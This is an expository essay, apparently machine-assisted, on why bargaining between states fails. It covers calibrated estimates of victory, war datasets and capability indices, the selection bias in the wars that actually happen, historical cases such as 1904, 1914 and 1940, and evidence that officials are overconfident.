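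If fighting costs each side 0.1, a strong A demands at least 0.55 of the disputed good, and a strong B will leave A no more than 0.45. They cannot agree on a settlement, although at the true odds any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 would be better for both than war. Calibration over many cases therefore does not guarantee agreement in any one of them. When only A is strong, both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.65 and can easily settle, although its true chance is 0.8.

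Better information can make bargaining fail more often. If neither side knew its own type, both would always estimate their odds at 0.5. They would never disagree, and their average Brier score would be 0.25. If each side learned only its own type, its score would improve to about 0.23, but with these costs a settlement would be impossible in a quarter of cases. If both sides knew both types, the score would improve further, to about 0.21, and they would agree every time. All three sets of estimates are calibrated. The disagreement arises because each side has information that the other lacks.

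This also affects what a researcher would find by looking only at wars. Suppose the sides fight only when both are strong. Each side would then have estimated a 65% chance of winning before every war but won only half of them, so both would look overconfident. Dawid proved that forecasters whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated over any set of cases selected using only what they knew at the time. But selecting the cases in which both sides are strong uses information that neither side had. The 65% estimates also leave out anything a side could learn from its opponent's readiness to fight.

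In *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, Burdzy and Pitman (2019) show that the average gap between two calibrated estimates of the same event is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so it never exceeds 0.5. In the example with strong and weak sides, the average gap is 0.15. The gap can reach 0.5 if the base rate is 0.5 and A knows who will win, while B knows only the base rate. A then puts its own chance of winning at 1 or 0, and B always puts its own at 0.5. Whenever A is going to win, the two estimates add up to 1.5.

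Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, prove that for any δ below 0.5, two calibrated estimates can differ by 1 − δ or more in at most 2δ/(1 + δ) of cases, counting gaps in both directions. A gap of 0.8 or more can occur in at most a third of cases, and one of 0.9 or more in at most 18%. Two calibrated governments could differ by as much as Russia and Japan apparently did in 1904, so that gap alone does not show that either was a poor judge of its chances.

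## What the record of past wars can predict

A forecaster can estimate A's chance of winning a possible war by starting with a set of similar past wars, called a reference class. If the side in A's position won 70% of them, 0.7 is a reasonable first estimate, which the forecaster can then adjust for whatever makes the new case different. The method needs a list of wars with reliably recorded outcomes and a way to tell which are similar. It also assumes that the wars that took place are representative of those that might have, which is doubtful because states settle many disputes without fighting.

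### Lists of wars and disputes

Most statistical research on war relies on the Correlates of War project, which in the 1960s assembled its first data on the capabilities of states. *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007* (2010) presents the project's lists of wars between states, wars within states, wars between a state and an outside non-state force, and wars in which no state took part. The interstate list contains 95 wars, or about one every two years.

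What counts as an interstate war depends on what counts as a state. The Correlates of War typology requires both sides to be on a list of states that had the means to assert their independence and play a role in international relations. *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (Gleditsch 2004) used a different list of independent states and identified additional interstate and civil wars. If a new list mostly added wars between large and small states, the base rate of victory for the stronger side would probably rise.

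By the project's own coding rules, more than 30% of the 95 wars also need a correction to at least one key fact, such as who took part, who started the war or who won. Wars with many participants are especially hard to code. France lost to Germany in 1940 but was on the winning side in 1945, so a list that gives each country one result for the Second World War must omit one of these facts.

Even without errors, 95 wars is a small sample. If the stronger side had won 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. Keeping only the 20 wars most like the new one would make the comparison more relevant, but the margin would grow to about 20 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

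Counting militarized disputes as well as wars gives many more cases. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) quotes a definition of these disputes as incidents in which one state, on its government's orders, openly threatens, displays or uses force against another. But a dispute can end without a battle because one state backs down, so the chance of prevailing in a dispute is not quite the same as p in the bargaining model.

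Researchers can also compare battles instead of whole wars. In records of several hundred battles from 1898 to 1987, the side with the more developed economy consistently fought better. But battles in the same war often involve the same armies and commanders, so 100 battles from five wars provide much less independent evidence than 100 separate wars. An army can also win most of its battles without winning the war, as the United States did in Vietnam.

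### The capability ratio

The standard measure of relative strength in this research is the capability ratio, which is one state's share of the pair's combined material capabilities. It comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which covers every state on the project's list from 1816 to 2022. The data set records six quantities for each year: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The project calculates each state's share of the world total for each quantity, then averages the six shares to get the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

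For example, a state might have 12% of the world's military spending, 10% of its soldiers, 14% of its iron and steel production, 12% of its energy consumption, 7% of its population and 5% of its urban population. Its CINC score is the average of these six shares, 0.10. Against an opponent that scores 0.025, its capability ratio is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.025), or 0.8.

Treating this ratio as the odds of victory would mean using Tullock's contest success function with CINC scores as strength and k = 1. There is no particular reason to expect that to work. The index gives steel the same weight as soldiers in both 1820 and 2020. It leaves out force employment, which Biddle stressed, and the distance an army has to travel to reach the enemy.

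The index also depends on the quality of its underlying figures, and the project warns that this quality varies greatly between states and years. In one early version, a typing error in the number of Russian military personnel in 2000 gave Russia a CINC score of 0.11 instead of 0.05. Against a state that scored 0.11, Russia would have looked like an equal, with a ratio of 0.5 instead of about 0.31.

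### Dispute Outcome Expectations scores

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes and found it barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which they report predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better.

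The capability ratio combines the six quantities by a fixed formula. Williams explains that Carroll and Kenkel instead entered them as separate predictors, so they could estimate from past disputes how much each one matters. According to *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, they first filled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which creates several complete versions of a data set with different plausible values for the missing entries. They then trained an ensemble of machine-learning models on these versions and combined the predictions. The resulting score estimates the probability that A would win if A and B fought, so it is much closer to p than the capability ratio is.

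Both measures use the same data, so the improvement has to come from how the models combine the figures. The capability ratio evidently loses some of the information that the six quantities contain about who will win.

A measure can be far better than the standard one and still leave the outcome of most disputes uncertain, because ten times a very small gain can still be a modest one. As an illustration, suppose the side with the higher capability ratio won 55% of disputes. A forecaster who gave it a 55% chance every time would have an average Brier score of 0.2475, against 0.25 for someone who always said 50%. A gain ten times as large would bring the score down to 0.225. A forecaster would get that score by identifying a 66% favourite in every dispute, and the favourite would still lose about one time in three.

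Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the capability ratio with DOE scores in 18 earlier studies that had used the ratio to control for power. The models usually fitted better, including on data not used to estimate them. Williams, who has compared many measures of power, says they are all strongly correlated and that choosing one over another is unlikely to make a massive difference to a study's results. Both can be right, because two measures may rank most pairs of states in much the same order, which is enough for many statistical studies, and still give quite different odds for a particular pair.

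In *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023) adapted the method to civil conflicts. Population and other national statistics are of little use for estimating how well an ethnic group would fight its government, and groups that have never rebelled have no record of fighting it. The researchers trained a model on 657 observations of conflicts in Africa and Asia between 1989 and 2016, with 198 predictors that included geography, weather and outside support. They used it to estimate the chance of victory for every group in their study, including those that had never fought.

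Few databases record who won these conflicts, so the researchers counted the side that lost fewer people relative to its population as the winner. In the small number of cases that Correlates of War also covers, this rule identified the right winner 82% of the time. It would pick the wrong winner in the wars Mack described, in which the stronger side lost fewer people but gave up first. By this rule the government won about 79.5% of the time, so a useful prediction method would have to be right more often than that to improve on always predicting a government victory.

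### Weapons, wealth and democracy

Souva (2023) argues in *Material military power* that indices such as CINC focus on latent power, the resources a state could turn into military force, and take too little account of the weapons it already has. His index covers 1865 to 2019 and is based mainly on major land, sea and air weapons, along with nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

Which approach gives better odds probably depends on how long the war will last. Steel mills and a large population are of little use in a six-week war, but in a long one they can replace an army's equipment several times over. A forecaster who uses Souva's index for a long war, or CINC for a short one, may rank the two sides in the wrong order. The length of a war is also hard to predict.

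*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer, 2018) compared military capabilities, wealth, and democracy as predictors of victory in interstate wars. All three increased a state's chance of victory. States with greater capabilities were more likely to win whether or not they were richer or more democratic than their opponents. Democracies did marginally better than wealthy states.

This finding and Carroll and Kenkel's verdict on the capability ratio can both be right, because a factor can have a real effect on average and still be a poor guide to individual cases. If the stronger side won 55% of the time, as in the example above, a researcher with enough disputes could be confident that the advantage was not due to chance, but knowing about it would hardly improve anyone's forecasts. Some of the difference may also arise because Henderson and Bayer studied wars rather than disputes.

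The advantage of democracies also has more than one possible explanation. Their armies may fight better, or their leaders may start only wars they expect to win because they could lose the next election after a failed war. If the second explanation is right, becoming a democracy would not improve a state's chances in a war forced on it.

### Forecasts from newer data

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested how well several large language models could forecast events in a war that was still going on. Their average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.5. The models were more reliable on downstream effects that followed from the structure of the situation than on what leaders intended.

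The score is one minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, this equals the average probability given to what happened. That is the scoring rule that rewards a general for claiming to be certain. According to the paper, assertive estimates can inflate the results. The questions were about particular developments in the war, so a good score would not mean that the models could predict who will win a war.

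Lawsuits give an idea of how well forecasters can do with more cases and better records. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used court records to forecast the outcomes of pending lawsuits and got 61% right. But forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than a 90% probability were right 95–97% of the time, so the probabilities could be used to identify the minority of cases that were highly predictable. Disputes between businesses and over intellectual property were among the hardest to predict, while injury claims and other torts were the easiest.

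A model of war outcomes might give reliable odds for a few very unequal pairs of states and predict little about the rest. But very unequal pairs have the most reason to settle without fighting, so they may rarely appear in the record of past wars.

### Why the wars that happen are a biased sample

Lists of past wars include only disputes that the two sides failed to settle, often because they disagreed about who would win. When the result is obvious to everyone, the weaker side usually does better by conceding. The lists therefore underrepresent easy victories, and a base rate taken from them will tend to understate the stronger side's chances in a dispute that has not yet led to war.

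Imagine 1,000 disputes between a stronger and a weaker state. In 750 of them, the weaker state has no strengths beyond those its rival can see, and would lose a war 90% of the time. In the other 250, it has a hidden advantage, such as better tactics, which gives it an even chance of winning. The weaker state knows whether it has this advantage, and is more willing to fight when it does. Suppose 2% of the first group and 20% of the second end in war.

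| | Disputes | Stronger side's chance of winning | Wars | Stronger side's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden advantage | 750 | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Hidden advantage | 250 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.8 | 65 | 38.5 |

The stronger side would win 80% of wars if every dispute led to one, but it wins only 59% of the wars that take place (38.5 out of 65). A historian with accurate records of all 65 wars would therefore underestimate the stronger side's chances in the average dispute by 21 percentage points. A longer list of wars would not correct this, because it would still leave out the disputes that the two sides settled.

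The right figure depends on whether the rival has already chosen to fight. A government that is deciding how much to demand, and knows nothing about its rival's hidden strengths, should put its chance of winning at 80%. If the rival then refuses to concede and goes to war, its refusal is evidence that it has an advantage, and 59% becomes the better estimate.

Selection also makes strength look less important than it is. Evenly matched states win half their wars, so an estimate from the wars in this example would show superior strength raising a state's chance of winning by 9 percentage points, when the true effect across all disputes is 30 points. This may explain some of the capability ratio's poor record. Carroll and Kenkel's data include disputes that stopped short of war, but states also choose whether to enter those, and a state with weak measured capabilities may enter one only when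 it has some other reason for confidence.

In Williams's analysis of pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, pairs with a larger gap in CINC scores had a lower probability of conflict, but the difference was negligible in practical terms. Inequality in CINC scores therefore can't be preventing many wars by itself. Hidden advantages, which no index measures, could still be preventing many.

The likelihood of conflict also depends on what each side already has. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a study by Reed and colleagues with DOE scores and found that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement holds most of the power. Within countries, Morelli and colleagues found that groups with a large gap between their estimated chance of beating the government and their share of political power were 30% to 50% more likely to fight the government. Both findings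 fit the bargaining model, in which a state prefers war to the existing division if its share is too far below its chance of victory.

If the groups that rebel tend to be those with better chances, governments would win more than 79.5% of the time against a typical group. Morelli and colleagues' model can correct for this as far as its 198 predictors capture how groups that fought differ from those that did not, but it can't account for anything the groups knew about themselves that the researchers did not.

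Selection can also raise one side's win rate, as it probably does for the states that start wars. Williams found that the stronger state in a pair is more likely to initiate a conflict. On his estimates, a state with ten times its opponent's CINC score is about one and a half times as likely as the opponent to start a conflict, so it would start about 60% of the conflicts between them. If it wins 80% of them whoever starts, initiators win 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, even though striking first gives them no advantage.

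States that attack may also have private reasons to expect success, which would raise the initiators' win rate further. Their targets' choices lower it, since a target that is sure to lose may give in before the attack. Most of the wars in the record of initiators began with a government that thought its chances were good, so the record is a poor guide for a government considering an attack its own generals advise against.

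### The odds for Russia and Japan in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War shows what the record of past wars could contribute to an actual estimate. The first step is to choose a reference class. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* points out that the rate at which any two countries fight in a given year is almost useless for estimating the chance that a war will start, since most pairs have nothing to fight about. The overall rate of winning is just as uninformative about who will win. If draws are left out, a side picked at random from all two-sided wars wins about half the time. This gives Russia a 0.5 chance of winning but uses nothing that anyone knew about Russia or Japan.

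Russia had roughly three times Japan's population and a peacetime army several times as large. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, this puts Russia above his threshold of 5 to 1. The stronger side won just over 70% of the wars above that threshold, but many of those were against guerrillas, whereas Russia and Japan could both be expected to fight with regular armies. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger one won 76% of the time, so 0.76 is a better starting estimate of Russia's chance of winning.

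This figure comes from wars that took place, so it might have been too low for Russia in 1903, when the two governments were still exchanging proposals. By February 1904, the Japanese cabinet had decided to fight, so the dispute belonged with the wars in the record and selection was no longer a reason to raise the estimate.

The next adjustment is for distance. Most of Russia's army was in Europe, thousands of kilometres from Manchuria, and the railway between the two had a single track. Suppose Russia could use only a quarter of its measured strength there. If k is 0.5, roughly the value that fits Arreguín-Toft's figures, dividing Russia's strength by 4 halves the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. That ratio falls from 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2, to about 1.6, and Russia's chance of winning falls to 0.61.

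This step is mostly judgement. If Russia could use half its strength, its chance of winning would be 0.69. If it could use a quarter but k were 1, its chance would be only 0.44. The importance of distance is also easy to see now that we know Japan won. A forecaster in 1904 might have made a smaller adjustment, or put more weight on the reinforcements Russia could send if the war lasted long enough.

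The Japanese chief of staff, who knew far more about his own army than any index measures, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Averaging his estimate with the figure of 0.61 gives Russia about a 0.56 chance of winning. Japan's victory does not prove that estimate right, but the Russian leaders' near-certainty had little support in the record even before the adjustment for distance. If they had put their chance at 0.61 instead of 0.95, the gap between the two sides' estimates would have been 0.11 rather than 0.45, and a settlement range would have existed if the two empires together expected war to cost more than about a ninth of the value of what they were disputing.

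## Contests without precedent

The estimate of Russia's chances in 1904 relied on wars between other states, because Russia and Japan had never fought each other. A first war between two states is the mildest kind of new contest. Most pairs of states have never fought, and wars between other pairs are still a usable reference class if both sides fight with familiar weapons in familiar ways.

The effect of an untried weapon is harder to estimate. Suppose A and B have equal forces apart from A's new weapon, which makes A between 1 and 4 times as strong. With k = 1 in the ratio formula, A's chance of winning is 0.5 if the weapon makes no difference and 0.8 if it makes A four times as strong. If A believes the high figure and B the low one, their estimates differ by 0.3. If fighting costs each of them 0.1, they can't settle, because the difference exceeds their combined cost of 0.2. They can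 learn from past wars how well the other side's troops fight, but not which multiplier is right.

In a new domain, such as the air in 1914 or computer networks more recently, the two sides may have no way to estimate the odds of victory from the forces on each side, and may disagree about what would count as winning. When the opponent is of a new kind, its endurance or goals may be unclear. A state that has only fought regular armies may know how many men a guerrilla movement has but not how long it would hold out, and people in a conflict with an AI system might not know what it was trying to achieve.

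### The argument from novelty

There is a simple argument that new contests are especially likely to end in bargaining failure:

1. Without past cases to count, each side has to estimate the odds of victory from models and analogies.
2. The two sides choose different models and analogies, and each tends to choose those that favour it.
3. Neither side allows enough for the chance that its model or analogy is wrong.
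4. Their estimates therefore move apart while both remain confident, and the gap can exceed the combined costs of fighting.

The French general Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies in the First World War, used a model that suited his views. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) recounts his claim that any improvement in firearms must help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch took this as mathematical proof that the machine gun strengthened the attack.

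The attackers in Foch's example have the advantage because he gave them twice as many men. Faster fire leaves the ratio of bullets at 2 to 1, so it does not change the odds under the ratio formula, although it raises the attackers' chances under Hirshleifer's difference formula. In Lanchester's equations, it only shortens the battle. Foch also left out cover. If trenches make the defenders so hard to hit that each attacker is less than a quarter as effective as each defender, the 1,000 defenders win under the square law.

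### Estimates without past cases

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace helps to test the argument, because it gives an estimate even when there are no past cases. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If A has won w of n comparable cases, the estimate of A's odds is then

(w + 1) / (n + 2).

Two sides with no past cases to go on can still reach a settlement if both follow the rule. With w and n both 0, each estimates A's chance of winning at 1/2. If each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, they can settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. The range would be the same if they had seen A win 500 of 1,000 similar wars.

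Now suppose both sides claim victory after a border clash. A counts it as a win, which raises its estimate to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 0.67. B counts it as a loss for A, which lowers B's estimate of A's odds to (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 0.33. A demands at least 0.57 and B will concede no more than 0.43, so no settlement is possible. The clash matters much less if the sides already agree on the results of a number of earlier cases. In the table, A and B have each won half of the agreed cases.

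| Agreed past cases | A's estimate after the clash | B's estimate of A's odds | Gap | Can they settle with total costs of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Only on an even split |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | Yes |

If two sides agree on n cases and then read one event in opposite ways, their estimates differ by 1/(n + 3). With 20 agreed cases, they would have to read six events in opposite ways to rule out a settlement.

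These results require each side to think it won the clash. If both think A won, they agree that A's chance of winning the conflict is 0.67. If each thinks it lost, A puts its own chance at 0.33 and B puts A's chance at 0.67, so the settlement range is wider than before. If each side judged the winner independently and at random, both would think they had won only a quarter of the time. A side that admitted it couldn't tell who had won might count the clash as half a win and half a loss, and keep its estimate at 0.5. A lack of precedent makes estimates easy to change, but it doesn't explain why the two sides' estimates would diverge.

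Ignorance also leads both sides to an estimate of 0.5 only if they divide up the possible outcomes in the same way. If B can think of one way for A to win and two ways to win itself, and treats all three as equally likely, it will start by putting A's chance of winning at 0.33. If A puts it at 0.5, their estimates differ by 0.17, which is nearly enough to prevent a settlement at these costs.

### Which cases count as similar

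There is good evidence that people in a dispute choose comparisons that suit them. *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, 1996) examined which other districts teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania considered comparable when negotiating pay. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, school board heads consistently listed towns where teachers earned little, while union heads listed towns where teachers earned a lot. Strikes were much more likely when the two lists had little overlap.

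This study examined what people thought was fair, not who they thought would win a strike. A bad relationship between a union and a board might also have caused both the different lists and the strike. However, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments showing that the bias itself leads to impasse, and that negotiators reach impasse less often when researchers reduce the bias. The paper attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

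The unions and school boards had many districts to choose from, so they could choose different precedents. The same could happen with wars, and a long record protects against disagreement only if both sides have to use all of it. Suppose A and B have fought 20 times and each has won ten. If each side dismisses four of its ten defeats as not comparable, A counts ten wins in 16 cases and estimates its odds at 0.61. B counts six wins for A in 16 cases and estimates A's odds at 0.39. With total costs of 0.2 they cannot settle, although they agree about who won each of the 20 wars.

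More information can make the bias worse. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes negotiation experiments in which background information about a dispute made each side's view of a fair settlement more self-serving. Negotiators also remembered more of the information that favoured their own position, and strikes lasted longer when the bias was larger. The bias was weaker after the two sides had negotiated. If leaders judge their military chances in the same way, a contest with a few ambiguous precedents may be more dangerous than one with none, because each side can interpret the precedents in its own favour.

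### Europe in 1914

Writers often cite the First World War as an example of leaders misjudging new weapons. Van Evera argues that in the decades before 1914, Europeans came to believe that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short and decisive, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. He considers this belief a principal cause of the war, partly because it made striking first look more valuable.

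Those weapons were not new in 1914, however, and any leaders who expected a short war had evidence against it. Van Evera lists four earlier wars that had shown the power of the defence, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War, and says that Europeans largely overlooked them. *Imagined War* (1914-1918-online, 2025) adds that many of the great powers sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War, and that newspapers had reported recent wars in more detail than ever before.

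Many historians now doubt that leaders in 1914 expected a short war. Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, concludes that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. According to 1914-1918-online, military leaders in all the major powers knew that a long war was possible or even likely. The Conversation's *Was Europe really ready for World War I?* calls the short war "a hope, not a calculation". Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, decided not to invade the Netherlands so that Germany could keep importing goods through Dutch ports, which would matter only if the war dragged on. Britain began raising armies that would not be ready until well into 1915.

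Many of the statements Van Evera quotes come from speeches and books on military doctrine, where generals and politicians had reason to sound confident. Diaries and planning decisions are probably a better guide to what leaders believed, so the newer view seems closer to the truth.

Leaders can expect a long war and still expect to win it. *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us* describes the German armies as aware of extreme dangers but supremely confident of victory. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, notes that both France and Germany celebrated when Russia ordered the general mobilisation that was certain to bring a European war. But he argues that Russian officials were not confident of winning and chose to fight because they cared so much about the outcome.

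Some of the disagreement about the odds came from different expectations about who would fight. Van Evera quotes Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, predicting in February 1914 that Britain would stay neutral. Some people in France and Russia expected Britain to join, and believed its economic pressure could end the war within four months. Suppose everyone agreed that Germany and its allies would win with probability 0.7 if Britain stayed out and 0.4 if it joined. If Germany thought there was a 20% chance of Britain joining, it would put its odds at 0.64. If France thought the chance was 90%, it would put Germany's odds at 0.43. That gap of 0.21 comes from different expectations about Britain, not about new weapons, and it is enough to prevent a settlement when total costs are 0.2.

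German leaders also believed that their chances were getting worse. Jarausch (2012), in *The illusion of limited war*, quotes Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's later admission that the war was "in a certain sense" preventive. His generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, finds the same reasoning in German military documents. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's summary of his paper, the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg sees similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. The two alliances could not both have been losing ground to each other, so if both thought they were, at least one was wrong about the trend.

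The armies misjudged how new weapons would change the way they had to fight. As The Conversation explains, attacking infantry could not fire and move at the same time, and no country's industry could produce enough ammunition to advance. Governments that failed to foresee this probably underestimated how much a war would harm them, which would have made the settlement range look narrower than it was. But shifting power and uncertainty about Britain seem to explain more of the decision to fight than the new weapons do.

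### France in 1940

Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, eight months into its war with France and Britain. Each side's expectations for this campaign show how well it could judge the odds, but they can't explain why bargaining had failed in 1939.

Allied leaders expected a war of several years. According to *Trying Not to Lose It*, they thought they would need about two years to become strong enough to attack. The German campaign against France took six weeks. May (2000), in *Strange Victory*, finds this outcome puzzling because Germany's forces were measurably weaker than those of France and its allies, even in tanks, and Germany's top military leaders thought attacking France was a long-odds gamble. Kirkus Reviews' review of the book says that almost nobody except Hitler believed France could lose.

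The French command and many German generals roughly agreed on the odds, and both thought France was the favourite. This is nearly the reverse of mutual optimism. Germany still attacked, because Hitler made the decision and was more optimistic than those generals.

Some of Hitler's generals also became more confident once the plan changed. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Victory* explains that the French were prepared for a battle in central Belgium, and that the Germans then came up with a different plan. They sent their armoured divisions through the Ardennes, the wooded hills further south, and on to the coast to cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. In *Germans invade the Low Countries*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro says that Manstein, Rundstedt and Guderian expected this to work, although seven armoured divisions would have to expose a flank 300 kilometres long. The historian Adam Tooze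 calls the logistical risk unprecedented.

Although the plan was new, it used familiar weapons. Both sides had used aircraft in the First World War, the Allies had used tanks in large numbers, and Germany had used armoured divisions in Poland months before. A French general who knew the plan could have moved troops to block it. The University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'* summarises May's view that the Allies' major error was to misunderstand what Germany intended to do. If May is right, their main problem was private information, because only the Germans knew the plan.

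Allied leaders may also have relied too heavily on a precedent. StrategyPage's *Book Review* reports that the French expected a long war to ruin the German economy, and then to win with a well-prepared offensive, which was roughly how the Allies had won in 1918. The First World War was an obvious reference class because it was the most recent war against the same opponent, but it gave them little help in judging the danger of a quick defeat.

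Germany's success does not prove that its doubting generals were wrong, since a well-organised counterattack on the exposed flank might have defeated the plan.

### Whether novelty makes states cautious

A state that has no idea how a war would go might be more reluctant to start one. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Suppose each side thinks its own chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and acts on the lowest figure to be safe. If each side expects to lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, A will accept any share above 0.2 and B will concede up to 0.8. That settlement range is three times as wide as if both were sure the odds were even. A frightening new weapon can also raise the losses each side expects from war. If each expected to lose 0.2 instead of 0.1, they could settle even if A put its chance of winning at 0.67 and B put A's chance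 at 0.33.

The Berlin blockade may be an example from the early nuclear age. In June 1948, the Soviet Union cut off road, rail and water access to the western sectors of Berlin. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and no state had yet started a war with a nuclear-armed opponent. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, proposed sending an armed convoy, but President Truman decided to supply the city by air. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft, and Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949.

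Both governments were careful, but they had reasons besides the novelty of the situation. Soviet troops greatly outnumbered Western ones around Berlin, and the Soviet Union was still recovering from a devastating war. Everyone also knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Still, the Soviet decision to impose a blockade against the only nuclear power was not especially cautious.

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009), a study of militarized disputes, found that states that had recently acquired nuclear weapons were more likely to respond to a challenge with one of their own, and that their opponents were more likely to respond to theirs. Both effects reversed as the states gained experience. This pattern gives no support to the idea that unfamiliarity makes states careful. If it did, the new nuclear states and their opponents would be most careful just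 after the weapons were acquired and become bolder as they got used to them. Part of the pattern may arise because states build nuclear weapons during dangerous rivalries, which can cool over time.

It is also unclear how much nuclear weapons reduce conflict in general. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, whereas earlier work had suggested that they were 2.7 million times less likely. There have been few such pairs and very few wars between them, so estimates can vary enormously with the statistical method. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. The caution that nuclear weapons produce may therefore sometimes lead states to fight indirectly instead of settling.

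The objection is strongest for weapons that both sides expect to be ruinous. If their combined losses from fighting are at least as large as the value of the disputed good, no difference in their estimates can rule out a settlement. A new weapon that seems to offer a quick and easy victory has the opposite effect, because it lowers the losses a government expects while leaving the odds uncertain. High expected losses do not always prevent war. The United States went to war with Iraq in 1991 despite forecasts that greatly exaggerated its losses.

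## Overconfidence about winning

Leaders can have plenty of precedents and still misjudge a war because they think too highly of their own side. Don Moore and Paul Healy pointed out in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means overrating your own ability or chances, overplacement means overrating yourself against others, and overprecision means being too certain of a judgement. People can make one error without the others. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores while believing that they did worse than others.

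A side that overestimates its chance of winning demands more, which can directly close the settlement range. If both sides overestimate their own chances, their errors add up. An overconfident government may also expect a shorter war with smaller losses, which narrows the range further.

Overrating an army does not always mean overrating its chance of winning. Suppose two armies each have a strength of 100 and k is 1 in the ratio formula. If A thinks its own army is worth 150, it estimates its chance of winning at 0.60. But if A overrates both armies by half, perhaps because it overestimates how effective tanks are, its estimate stays at 0.50. A could also reach 0.60 by judging its own army correctly and estimating B's at 67. An error about military strength therefore affects bargaining only if it leads to overplacement or underplacement.

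Overprecision pushes estimates towards 0 or 1. This does little harm if both sides expect the same winner, but it magnifies any disagreement about who that will be. Suppose the combined costs of fighting are 0.2. If each side has reason to give itself a 0.55 chance of winning, the estimates add up to 1.10, and the sides can settle because the excess over 1 is smaller than those costs. If overprecision raises each estimate to 0.75, the total is 1.50 and they can't settle.

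Overprecision can also cause a war when some settlements would leave both sides better off than fighting, by making one side ignore the chance that its opponent is strong. In Slantchev and Tarar's single-offer game, suppose the opponent would win with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and war costs each side 0.2. Either kind of opponent would accept an offer of 0.4, but a strong one would fight if offered 0.2. The lower offer is worth the risk only if the chance of a strong opponent is less than a third.

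If the evidence supports a 40% chance that the opponent is strong, a side that reads it correctly offers 0.4 and avoids war. An overprecise side might put the chance at 10%, offer 0.2, and run a 40% risk of a war it thinks very unlikely. Too much certainty can also prevent war, if a side is so sure its opponent is strong that it offers more than it needs to.

### Friedman's survey of officials

The largest set of evidence about officials concerns overprecision. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, giving 63,130 assessments. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence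 than the rest of the world combined.

When the officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared them with members of the public who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and with online respondents who took the same survey as one group of officials.

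| Stated chance | True for officials | True for the Good Judgment Project | True for online respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The tournament asked different questions, so the officials may have been worse calibrated than its participants partly because their questions were harder. The online respondents are a fairer comparison, and the officials did only slightly better than them.

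The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They knew something about the subjects, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. Saying 90% about statements that are true 58% of the time gives an average Brier score of about 0.35, while saying 58% gives 0.24. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

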